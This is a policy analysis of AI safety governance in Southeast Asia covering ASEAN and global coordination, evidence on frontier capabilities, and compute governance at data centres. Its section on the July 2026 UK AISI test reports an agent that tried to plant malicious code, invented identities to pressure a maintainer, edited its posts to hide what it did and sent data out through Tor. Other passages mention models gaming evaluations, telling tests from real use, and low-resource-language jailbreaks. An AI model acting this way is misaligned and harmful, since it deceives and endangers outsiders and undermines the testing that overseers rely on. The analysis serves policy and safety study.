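In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference of AI researchers, and the next month the participants published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary by IMDA staff, counts more than 100 expert contributors from 11 countries. They included Americans and Chinese, and people from universities, governments and companies. All took part as individuals. No government signed the document, and it creates no duties.

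The contributors divide safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out what a model can do and how much harm could follow, for instance through uplift studies. Development means building systems that reliably do what people intend. Control means watching a system after release and stepping in when it misbehaves, including shutting it down if it resists. The contributors also look for subjects where rivals gain from working together, as competing aircraft makers do when they share safety information. For example, a reliable way to check that nobody has tampered with a model would help both American and Chinese companies without giving either a better product to sell.

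This is the "continued study" that the 2025 Guide asks for, with specific research questions. A second conference in 2026 updated the priorities. Beforehand, Teo said she expected multi-agent systems, in which many AI agents interact, to feature prominently (Teo, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*).

Singapore's AI Safety Institute does the testing. The government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the institute in 2024. It was the only founding member from ASEAN in the network of such bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members test models together, and Singapore helps lead this work. In one joint round, they put harmful requests to models in ten languages and five categories of harm. The languages included Malay but not Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese or Khmer.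 In a later round on AI agents, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the part on cyberattack.

Other Singaporean testing has also concentrated on everyday harms. More than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries probed four models, including Claude and SEA-LION, for cultural stereotypes (GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*). In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard*, 2026). A ministry in Vientiane could write such a standard into its contracts without a new AI law. Even the region's best-equipped tester has therefore left much of the work on the most dangerous capabilities to its partners. Supporters of the global route can call this a sensible division of labour, since the British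 institute has more specialists and better access to unreleased models.

### Which members take part

Singapore has joined most of the main international statements on advanced AI since 2023, and few of its neighbours have.

| Statement | ASEAN states that joined | What it contributes on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | Recognises that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
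| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Singapore | Supports cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | Intention to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | Little; mostly access, jobs and sustainability |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (first list) | Singapore | Testing before release; possible new institution |
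| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None | Common evaluation framework covering weapons, cyberattack and loss of control |

Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Timor-Leste and Vietnam joined none of the six statements. Malaysia's absence is surprising because it will host the secretariat of ASEAN AI Safe. Participation was widest at the 2025 Paris summit (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Singapore launches new AI safety initiatives*, 2025), whose statement has the least to do with frontier risk. This may be because governments prefer to sign texts about access and jobs, or because France invited more of them.

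Even Singapore did not sign the most detailed text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test results and methods. A Thai regulator could use the repository although Thailand did not sign the declaration, which supports leaving the work to others. The governments also recognised that laws should set out who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Southeast Asian governments have an interest in those laws but are not yet part of the discussion.

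The UN is different because all eleven ASEAN states are members. Guterres said its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, would give "every country, and every stakeholder, a voice" (UN India). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has a co-chair from the region, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She leads it with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Members serve in a personal capacity, so Ressa does not represent the Philippines or ASEAN, and she is best known for her work on disinformation.

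Singapore also convenes the Forum of Small States there, a bloc of about 108 members that is much larger than ASEAN (Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). The forum gives Singapore another way to gather support when ASEAN cannot agree, though Indonesia and Vietnam are far too populous to belong.

### The Secretary-General's line

Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, supported much of the argument for handling frontier risk globally in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. He said that no country can deal with AI alone and that a safe future becomes harder to reach the longer the technology develops without "universal rules". He concluded from the Geneva dialogue that governments need concrete actions to show when they meet again in 2027.

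Kao wants global rules with a regional voice in them. He presented ASEAN AI Safe as in line with global calls for an international network on AI safety risks. He also hoped that ASEAN and China together could help a "broader coalition" shape the rules, so that the largest powers did not write them alone. But he offered no ASEAN proposal for those rules, and one about dangerous capabilities would have been a good start.

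### Slow talks and absent builders

The precedents for a UN convention suggest that it would be slow. Balakrishnan cited climate change and the law of the sea. Governments negotiated the law of the sea convention from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect in 1994. Even for the much smaller incident-reporting pilot, the next step is expert talks with no timetable (EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026)). However, slowness is a weak reason to prefer ASEAN, whose own safety network had still not been formally established nine months after leaders announced it.

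A more serious problem is that the two most important states building frontier models, the United States and China, are currently largely absent from the global talks that critics worry such states will dominate. Neither had signed the September call when it came out, and Britain, France, Japan and India were missing too (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports that Donald Trump repeated his claim that week that warnings about AI safety are a hoax and said he would not stifle the technology's growth. Britain, France and Japan signed the November declaration in Paris, but the United States and China did not. The two are setting up their own AI hotline, which does not include any Southeast Asian government.

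Like a regional body, a global body without Washington and Beijing can't make the main developers do anything. The Paris Declaration partly avoids this problem because three large American companies signed it without their government. No Chinese company did, and the region buys many of its cheaper models from China. But China sends delegates to the UN, hosts the Shanghai conference and has a partnership with ASEAN, so for Chinese models the regional route may be at least as promising as the European-led one.

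### One member and eleven

Singapore doesn't claim to speak for its neighbours. Balakrishnan introduced it to the Security Council in 2025 as "a tiny city state in the heart of Southeast Asia" (Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). But if it is the only Southeast Asian country represented in a global body, its priorities become the region's by default. Singapore is rich, has its own testers and wants to be a hub for AI companies. Cambodia has different problems, including scam centres and safety tests that often leave out Khmer.

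Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, made the case for a regional body at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He said that rules exist only on paper without agencies to enforce them, and that ASEAN needs its own institutions to sustain AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

Each Southeast Asian government has its own seat at the UN, so none needs Singapore to speak for it. But a diplomat from Laos who also covers trade and climate may get a draft on capability thresholds only a few days before the vote, with nobody at home to ask whether the numbers make sense. A regional network could prepare a short analysis for all eleven delegations, and each could then vote as it liked.

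Supporters of the two routes can therefore agree on a good deal. The September call is addressed to regional organisations as well as governments, and the European Commission signed it alongside several EU members. ASEAN's secretary-general would need the consent of all eleven governments to sign. Agreeing on a common paper for the 2027 session of the Global Dialogue would be easier, and Singapore, which takes the ASEAN chair that year (Xinhua), would be well placed to draft it. Tan Kiat How, a senior Singaporean minister, has said that countries with different rules can still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). ASEAN could use the paper to ask the institutes to add the region's missing languages to their next joint tests.

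Incident reporting could work in the same way. Wong wants small groups of interested countries from different regions to develop the tools. This should be faster than waiting for everyone, but it would leave out governments without staff to spare. If ASEAN AI Safe collected reports in the pilot's categories, the pilot would receive cases from Myanmar's neighbours as well as from Singapore, and Laos would get the warnings without joining another international group.

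## Whether dangerous capabilities already reach Southeast Asia

How soon the region needs any of these measures depends partly on whether dangerous AI is already within its reach. In the 2025 Guide, ASEAN gave two reasons for leaving frontier risk to the future: a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control, and its view that frontier risks, or the models behind them, were "not widespread" in the region. Both can now be checked against later events. Misuse is easier to assess than loss of control, because researchers can count users and test what a downloaded model can do. The evidence on loss of control comes mostly from laboratories in Britain and the United States and bears on Southeast Asia only indirectly.

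### Expert opinion on control

The claim about control was a fair summary in January 2025. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues held a weaker version of it, judging that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. By then AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and the length of tasks they can finish has kept growing.

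They also found that testing had become less reliable, because models find loopholes in evaluations and now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model might therefore behave well in a laboratory and differently in a bank in Jakarta, and its developer might miss a dangerous capability before release. This weakens the consensus, since experts who think that a model cannot escape control rely partly on such tests. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said in an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that there was now empirical evidence for some of them, including early signs of deception and cheating.

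Developers' reports about their own models concern misuse more than loss of control. Companies including three leading developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025). Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT agent in July. In February 2026, OpenAI added safeguards against hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex.

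The companies had failed to rule out that these models had crossed a threshold, which is weaker than finding that they had. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practice, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold people back. ASEAN's claim of a consensus covered only control, so it does not bear on this evidence.

### The July 2026 test

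The most serious public evidence about control is the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. They left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and they switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. Both choices were common practice, because the aim was to measure the most a model could do.

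Agents took 19 actions against outsiders, spread over ten runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times. About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore included such an action, though one agent took most of the actions in a single long effort.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts and instructions online, which other agents in the test found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

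The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They shut down every run within an hour.

The incident supports only limited conclusions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no solution inside the simulation. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute could not tell when the agent recognised that its targets were real. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

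Anthropic has described four other incidents, all in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

None of this was loss of control, and the agents at UK AISI did not try to break out of their isolated machines. So ASEAN's claim still holds if it means only that no AI system can make itself fully independent of people. But it is a poor reason to wait, because an agent has now deceived people to get past their objections, and specialists took three days to notice.

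Southeast Asia's exposure to such behaviour is harder to judge. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and most customers get a related model, Fable 5, which has the filters that Mythos 5 lacks. A Malaysian company that buys Fable 5 is therefore not using the system that UK AISI tested.

However, the region could also be harmed without using the model. Developers worldwide build on the same open-source projects, so if the maintainer had approved the malicious code, it could have ended up in a hospital's software in Surabaya as easily as in Leeds. The hospital would have needed good basic security, which UK AISI recommends to organisations in general.

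Tests could also cause harm from inside the region if its own institutes start running agents like these. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 research agenda lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among its priorities. A new testing team in Manila or Hanoi would need such infrastructure before running similar tests.

### How many people use AI models

If ASEAN meant that advanced models themselves were not widespread, its claim is now out of date. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use any generative AI product. The estimates use anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's own software, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Singapore ranked second in the world, with twice the American share. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam posts second-highest AI adoption in Southeast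 Asia* (2026) gives the figures for four other ASEAN members.

| Place | People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% |
| United States | 31.3% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% |
| Malaysia | 21.8% |
| Philippines | 20.1% |
| World | 17.8% |
| Thailand | 12.4% |

The Vietnamese figure is equivalent to about 18 million people. Thailand was the only one of these five members below the world average, and its share had grown by 36 percent since the first half of 2025, compared with 31 percent in Laos and about 25 percent in Vietnam and Cambodia. Thailand's share reached 13.4 percent in the second quarter, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

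These numbers include people who only use a simple image generator, so they overstate the use of highly advanced models. Data on ChatGPT are a closer measure of that use. The Daily Tribune (2026) reported a survey in which 42.4 percent of Filipino internet users aged 16 and over used ChatGPT, the sixth-highest share in the world. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's estimate that 20 percent of working-age Filipinos use any generative AI. Microsoft also counts people who are offline, but that would explain the gap only if fewer than half of working-age Filipinos were online, and far more than half are. At least one of the methods must be quite inaccurate, and perhaps both are.

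Price is unlikely to hold back use for long. By October 2025 OpenAI was selling a ChatGPT plan for less than five dollars a month in every ASEAN state except Singapore, and its weekly users in Southeast Asia had reportedly increased fourfold (Gülen (2025)). According to OpenAI's own data, ChatGPT has grown fastest in relative terms in Africa, Asia and less developed countries since July 2023 (OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*).

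The number of users matters for fraud, where harm grows with the number of criminals who have good tools. But an attack on a port or the release of a pathogen takes only a few people, so even if advanced models had been rare in ASEAN in 2025, that would have been weak evidence about whether a determined group there could get one.

### Open-weight models

A group that wants a model without filters can download one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind the best models in hacking.

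The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

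They also tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best models turned about half of the flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, the most severe outcome, while K3 did this with none of them.

The testers concluded that K3 could, by itself, attack a small and weakly defended organisation once someone had given it a way in. The test network was easier to attack than a real one, since nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. However, the gap between K3 and the American models is smaller for a criminal than it was in the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

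Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, after removing hacking material from the model's training text and practice exercises. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

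| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had about three months earlier. General training in programming evidently teaches much of the hacking skill too. Moonshot's standard also shifts, because a company that promises only not to extend the frontier can release a stronger model each time a rival has released one.

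The weights became public on 4 November, and on 3 December K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). K3's weights came with a restrictive licence (*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, 2026), which may affect a bank in Bangkok but will not deter a scam compound. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, according to Baptista, but these could affect only future releases.

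At half a byte per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has, so a user would have to rent or buy a powerful server. The cost would deter a casual user but not a criminal business that already employs thousands of people.

The same openness helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a good argument in Southeast Asia, where no government was among the launch partners of Anthropic's programme for finding flaws. An Indonesian ministry could run K3.1 Pro on its own servers without sending its code abroad. But it would need engineers to repair the flaws the model found, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which side will gain more from AI, but attackers seem likely to gain more at first in countries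 with few security staff.

### Attacks on targets in the region

Anthropic has documented at least one AI-assisted cyber operation against a Southeast Asian country. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a Chinese group that used Claude against Vietnam for nine months. The apparent targets included large telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. The group used Claude for 12 of the 14 kinds of activity in a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour.

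This shows exposure more clearly than any benchmark, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped. The group was evidently skilled and might have achieved the same results more slowly without AI. More generally, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software.

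Anthropic could discover the group and cut it off because the requests went through its own servers. If the group had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the requests. Known cases therefore come mostly from closed models, and attacks with open-weight models are probably undercounted. The victim might infer from the attack's speed that AI was involved, but would struggle to prove which model the attackers had used.

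### Safeguards in regional languages

Filters on closed models protect the region only if they also work in its languages, and the best-known tests found large gaps. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested 520 harmful English requests that had been machine-translated into other languages. An attacker who could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn got a harmful answer 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Requests in Hmong, which is spoken in Vietnam, Laos and Thailand, succeeded 29 percent of the time, and requests in Thai about 10 percent.

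*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data, such as Javanese, as in well-supported ones, such as Vietnamese.

These results are three years old, and developers have since improved both their filters and their models' command of languages, though the two do not necessarily improve together. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in AI use in Asia to better support for local languages. The benchmark it cites measures knowledge rather than refusals, and Indonesian is the only Southeast Asian language among the 14 it covers. If a model's Khmer improves faster than its refusals in Khmer, its harmful answers become more accurate and easier to follow, which makes the gap more dangerous.

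Bengio and colleagues found that English speakers can also still get harmful answers from some models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The language gap matters most for users who don't know these techniques, and much less for open-weight models, because anyone with the right skills can remove their safeguards.

Joint tests by government institutes have left out most of Southeast Asia's main languages. The region therefore still lacks a recent public measurement of how AI models behave in those languages, though its own universities could make one at low cost.

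### Findings that would change the answer

The current evidence on hacking supports acting now, mainly by improving ordinary security and sharing warnings. A more realistic test could weaken that case. Researchers could copy the network of a typical provincial hospital, add the monitoring that a modest budget allows, and let K3.1 Pro attack it repeatedly. If the model nearly always failed, ASEAN could reasonably treat AI-assisted hacking as part of its existing cybersecurity work. Governments would need to hurry if it often succeeded, because criminals already have the model.

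For biological weapons, the most important evidence would come from an uplift study testing how much an open-weight model helps beginners grow a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. If the model helped them greatly, developers could not fix the problem with later safeguards, so the region would need better disease surveillance and controls on laboratory supplies. If the model made no difference, ASEAN could leave most of the work on biological weapons to developers and foreign institutes for now.

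Equal refusal rates across the region's national languages would remove one of the better arguments for regional testing, while a large gap in Lao or Burmese would give ASEAN a specific problem to raise with developers.

Loss of control would become a direct concern for Southeast Asia if a commercially available agent, with its safeguards on, deceived outsiders during ordinary work. It would be even more serious, wherever it happened, if an agent kept working after its operator tried to stop it. Reassuring evidence is harder to produce. In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. A better sign would be a year or two in which companies monitored agents in real use, published what they found and reported no such cases.

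## Whether hosting data centres gives leverage

Southeast Asian governments cannot make Anthropic or Moonshot test a model, but they can set conditions for what foreign companies build on their land. One of the world's larger collections of AI chips is now in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and developers plan more nearby. The leverage this gives depends on who controls the chips, what the host can find out about their use, and how easily the customers could go elsewhere.

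### Capacity in Johor, Singapore, Batam and Thailand

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW). *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (Foo, 2026) gives mid-2026 figures for Johor and Bangkok from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield. The figure for running capacity in Singapore is from another consultancy, Knight Frank, as reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). The table includes only one running site and one planned campus for Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, so the true totals there are higher.

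| Place | Running | Under construction | Pipeline, including construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 1,110 MW | 602 MW | 3,088 MW |
| Singapore | 1,118 MW | No figure | 200 MW, allocated in August 2026 |
| Bangkok | 134 MW | 859 MW | 2,084 MW |
| Batam | At least 72 MW | No figure | At least 360 MW |

The figures for running capacity are fairly reliable, and Knight Frank gives the same number for Johor. The pipeline figures are much less reliable. Knight Frank puts Johor's pipeline at 8,542 MW, nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's estimate, probably because the two count early announcements differently. Many announced projects will open late or not at all. In December 2024, 38 Malaysian data centres had contracts for up to 5,900 MW of electricity and were using 405 MW.

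Thailand's data-centre sector is growing quickly from a small base. In May 2026 the country's Board of Investment approved three data-centre projects worth about 27 billion US dollars, according to its announcement, *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges*. TikTok's expansion accounts for about 25 billion of that. In Batam, at least 16 new data centres are at various stages of development although water and electricity are limited, according to *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies* (Fadli, 2026).

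### Landlords, chip owners and tenants

One company may run a data centre's building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips and decide what they compute. A host state usually deals with the company that runs the building, which may know little about the AI models the chips are used for.

| Site | Runs or develops the building | Owns the chips | Uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
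| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor (running) | DayOne, based in Singapore | Unknown | Unknown |
| Oracle Batam (running) | DayOne | Oracle | Oracle's cloud customers |
| Batam campus (planned) | DayOne, as development partner | Firmus, an Australian company | AI companies that rent from Firmus |
| TikTok expansion, Thailand (approved) | Unclear | TikTok | TikTok |

The first row matters most for frontier risk. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya* that this campus has the computing power of 584,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip used as a common unit. By its count, the world's five largest AI data centres are all in the United States and range from about 769,000 to 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. So Johor already has a site with about three-quarters of the computing power of the fifth-largest, and the public doesn't know whose chips are in it.

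In December 2024, Bridge Data Centres operated 32 percent of Malaysia's built data centre capacity, DayOne 29 percent and AirTrunk 13 percent, according to BeBeez. Malaysia could therefore have reached about three-quarters of its capacity by dealing with just these three companies. Operators often share customers too. Mingtiandi's *ByteDance Eyes $2.4B Investment in Malaysia Data Centres, AI Hub* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leased a Bridge site in Johor, and BeBeez adds that DayOne worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance.

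### A worked example in Batam

Firmus (2026) has announced a 360 MW campus in Batam with up to 170,000 Nvidia accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. It should start running in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*. Wong and colleagues point out that Indonesia supplies the land and the power. Firmus will sell the computing time, and Nvidia will take a share of the revenue.

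The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice (its utilisation), times the number of seconds. A Blackwell chip, one of the types Firmus plans to use, can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At an assumed utilisation of 35 percent, the whole campus would manage

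170,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

It would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 hours and 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

But Firmus plans a mixture of chips, including the newer Rubin. NVIDIA rates a site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 160 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at the same precision, or 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip. It also says such a site needs 100 MW, so a 360 MW campus could power about 144,000 Rubin chips rather than 170,000. The real mixture probably lies between the first two rows of the table.

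| Chips on the campus | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 Blackwell | 19 hours | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 144,000 Rubin | 14 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 170,000 Rubin | 12 hours | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

The least certain input is utilisation. At 20 percent, the Blackwell campus would need 33 hours to reach 10²⁵. Training at lower precision would be faster, since NVIDIA's 8-bit training figure for Rubin is more than four times its 16-bit figure. The chips will also arrive gradually through 2027 and 2028, and Firmus plans to rent them to many customers, so a single run may never use the whole site. However, a customer with a tenth of the Blackwell chips would pass 10²⁵ in about eight days and narrowly pass California's 10²⁶ threshold in 90 days.

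On the same assumptions, the chips already at Nusajaya, in Johor, could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 14 hours if they all worked on one run. The region could therefore already host the training of a frontier model, even though none of its own companies could afford to train one. A host state that wanted to be told only about frontier training would need a reporting threshold above 10²⁵, because a large customer would pass that level within days.

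### What a host state can require

Research on "compute governance", the use of computing power as a point of control over AI, explains why governments might start with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the chips. A copied algorithm takes up no space, whereas Epoch AI could use satellite images to follow the construction of the Nusajaya campus, which cost an estimated 17.9 billion dollars.

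Southeast Asian governments already use two of the powers that hosting data centres gives them, over land and electricity. New projects in Johor must show where their electricity will come from, and the state has banned two categories of very water-intensive data centre, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The state of Selangor wants 30 percent local content. In Batam, the electricity company PLN Batam has agreed to supply DayOne with about 450 MW for a campus at Kabil, according to The Jakarta Post's *Batam powers ahead as Southeast Asia's emerging hyperscale data center hub* (2026). Firmus will probably use this site, since cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 percent to the chips' own consumption.

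None of these conditions concerns what the chips compute. Malaysia's national policy even favours AI. Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that the government had limited approvals for other data centres while AI projects kept their priority. This makes political sense, because people in Johor can see a water shortage and have protested against a data centre, whereas nobody has protested about dangerous capabilities. But a process for setting conditions already exists, and a government could use it for safety too.

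A host government could begin by requiring customer checks like those banks do. A company renting out more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would have to know who the customer was, who owned the customer, and roughly what the chips were for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes cloud providers as intermediaries who could keep such records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules.

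The host could also require developers to report any training run above a computation threshold. Developers covered by EU or California rules already have to estimate their training computation, so reporting it to Malaysia as well would take little extra work. The report could include the developer's published safety framework and an emergency contact. ASEAN's texts contain no such requirements, though a reporting rule would fit easily among the 2025 Guide's recommendations on accountability.

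Inspection would let officials check that the chips an importer declared are still in the building and compare a tenant's report with the provider's billing records. Serial numbers help with the first task and are fairly simple to check, but the second needs engineers whom most of these governments would have to hire.

A government's bluntest power is to refuse a data centre a permit or tell the utility to disconnect it. But Firmus's campus will have many customers, and cutting the power to stop one would stop them all. Ordering the provider to close a single account would be more practical, and might matter most in an emergency. If an AI agent running on servers in Johor were attacking hospitals in Thailand, Malaysia could have it stopped quickly, provided officials knew which company to call. Compiling a list of contacts would cost little and would not require a threshold.

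### What a host state cannot see

Each party involved in a data centre sees a different part of its operation. The host state sees the land, the electricity contract and, in theory, the imports. The building's operator sees how much power each hall draws. A cloud provider knows who rents the chips and for how long. Only the tenant, who writes the code and chooses the data, knows what the model learns.

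Power use can still reveal something about the work a data centre is doing, because training keeps thousands of chips busy on a single job for weeks, while answering users' questions (known as inference) rises and falls with the time of day. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers can use information they mostly already have to estimate how much computation a customer has used, and whether the work looks like training or inference, without reading the customer's data.

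A determined tenant could make a training run harder to identify by splitting it between Johor and Texas, or by renting through several companies. Some newer training methods also look a lot like inference from outside, because a model that learns from its own attempts at a task spends much of its training generating answers. Techniques applied after the initial training, which Bengio and colleagues discuss, cause a similar problem for any host that relies on counting operations.

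More importantly, none of these records would show whether a model is dangerous. If a tenant in Batam trained a model for 90 days, truthfully reported 10²⁶ operations and passed every customer check, Indonesia would know that someone had built a very capable model, but not whether it could guide a novice through growing a pathogen. Someone would have to test the finished model to find out, and it may leave Batam as a file as soon as training ends. Hosting can therefore help a government decide when to ask for a test, but the test is still needed.

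### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has gone further than its neighbours in regulating the chips themselves. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone sending such chips out of Malaysia or through it needs a permit. The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods not on the country's control list. It requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has good reason to suspect that the goods will be used for a restricted activity.

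In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law firm Rahmat Lim points out a gap between the announcement and the law. The act defines restricted activities as those that support weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. On a plain reading, a trader with no reason to suspect a link to such weapons need not notify anyone. The ministry may apply the rule more widely. The directive covers chips from any country, not just American ones. A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to ten million ringgit (about 2.4 million dollars), and a company can be fined twice that.

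Malaysia therefore already has a law that connects AI hardware with weapons of mass destruction and makes violations punishable by prison, which goes well beyond ASEAN's guidance. But the law addresses where chips go, and American concern that chips were reaching China prompted it. It doesn't apply to a foreign company that rents chips inside Malaysia, whatever the company trains on them.

### Smuggling and lawful renting

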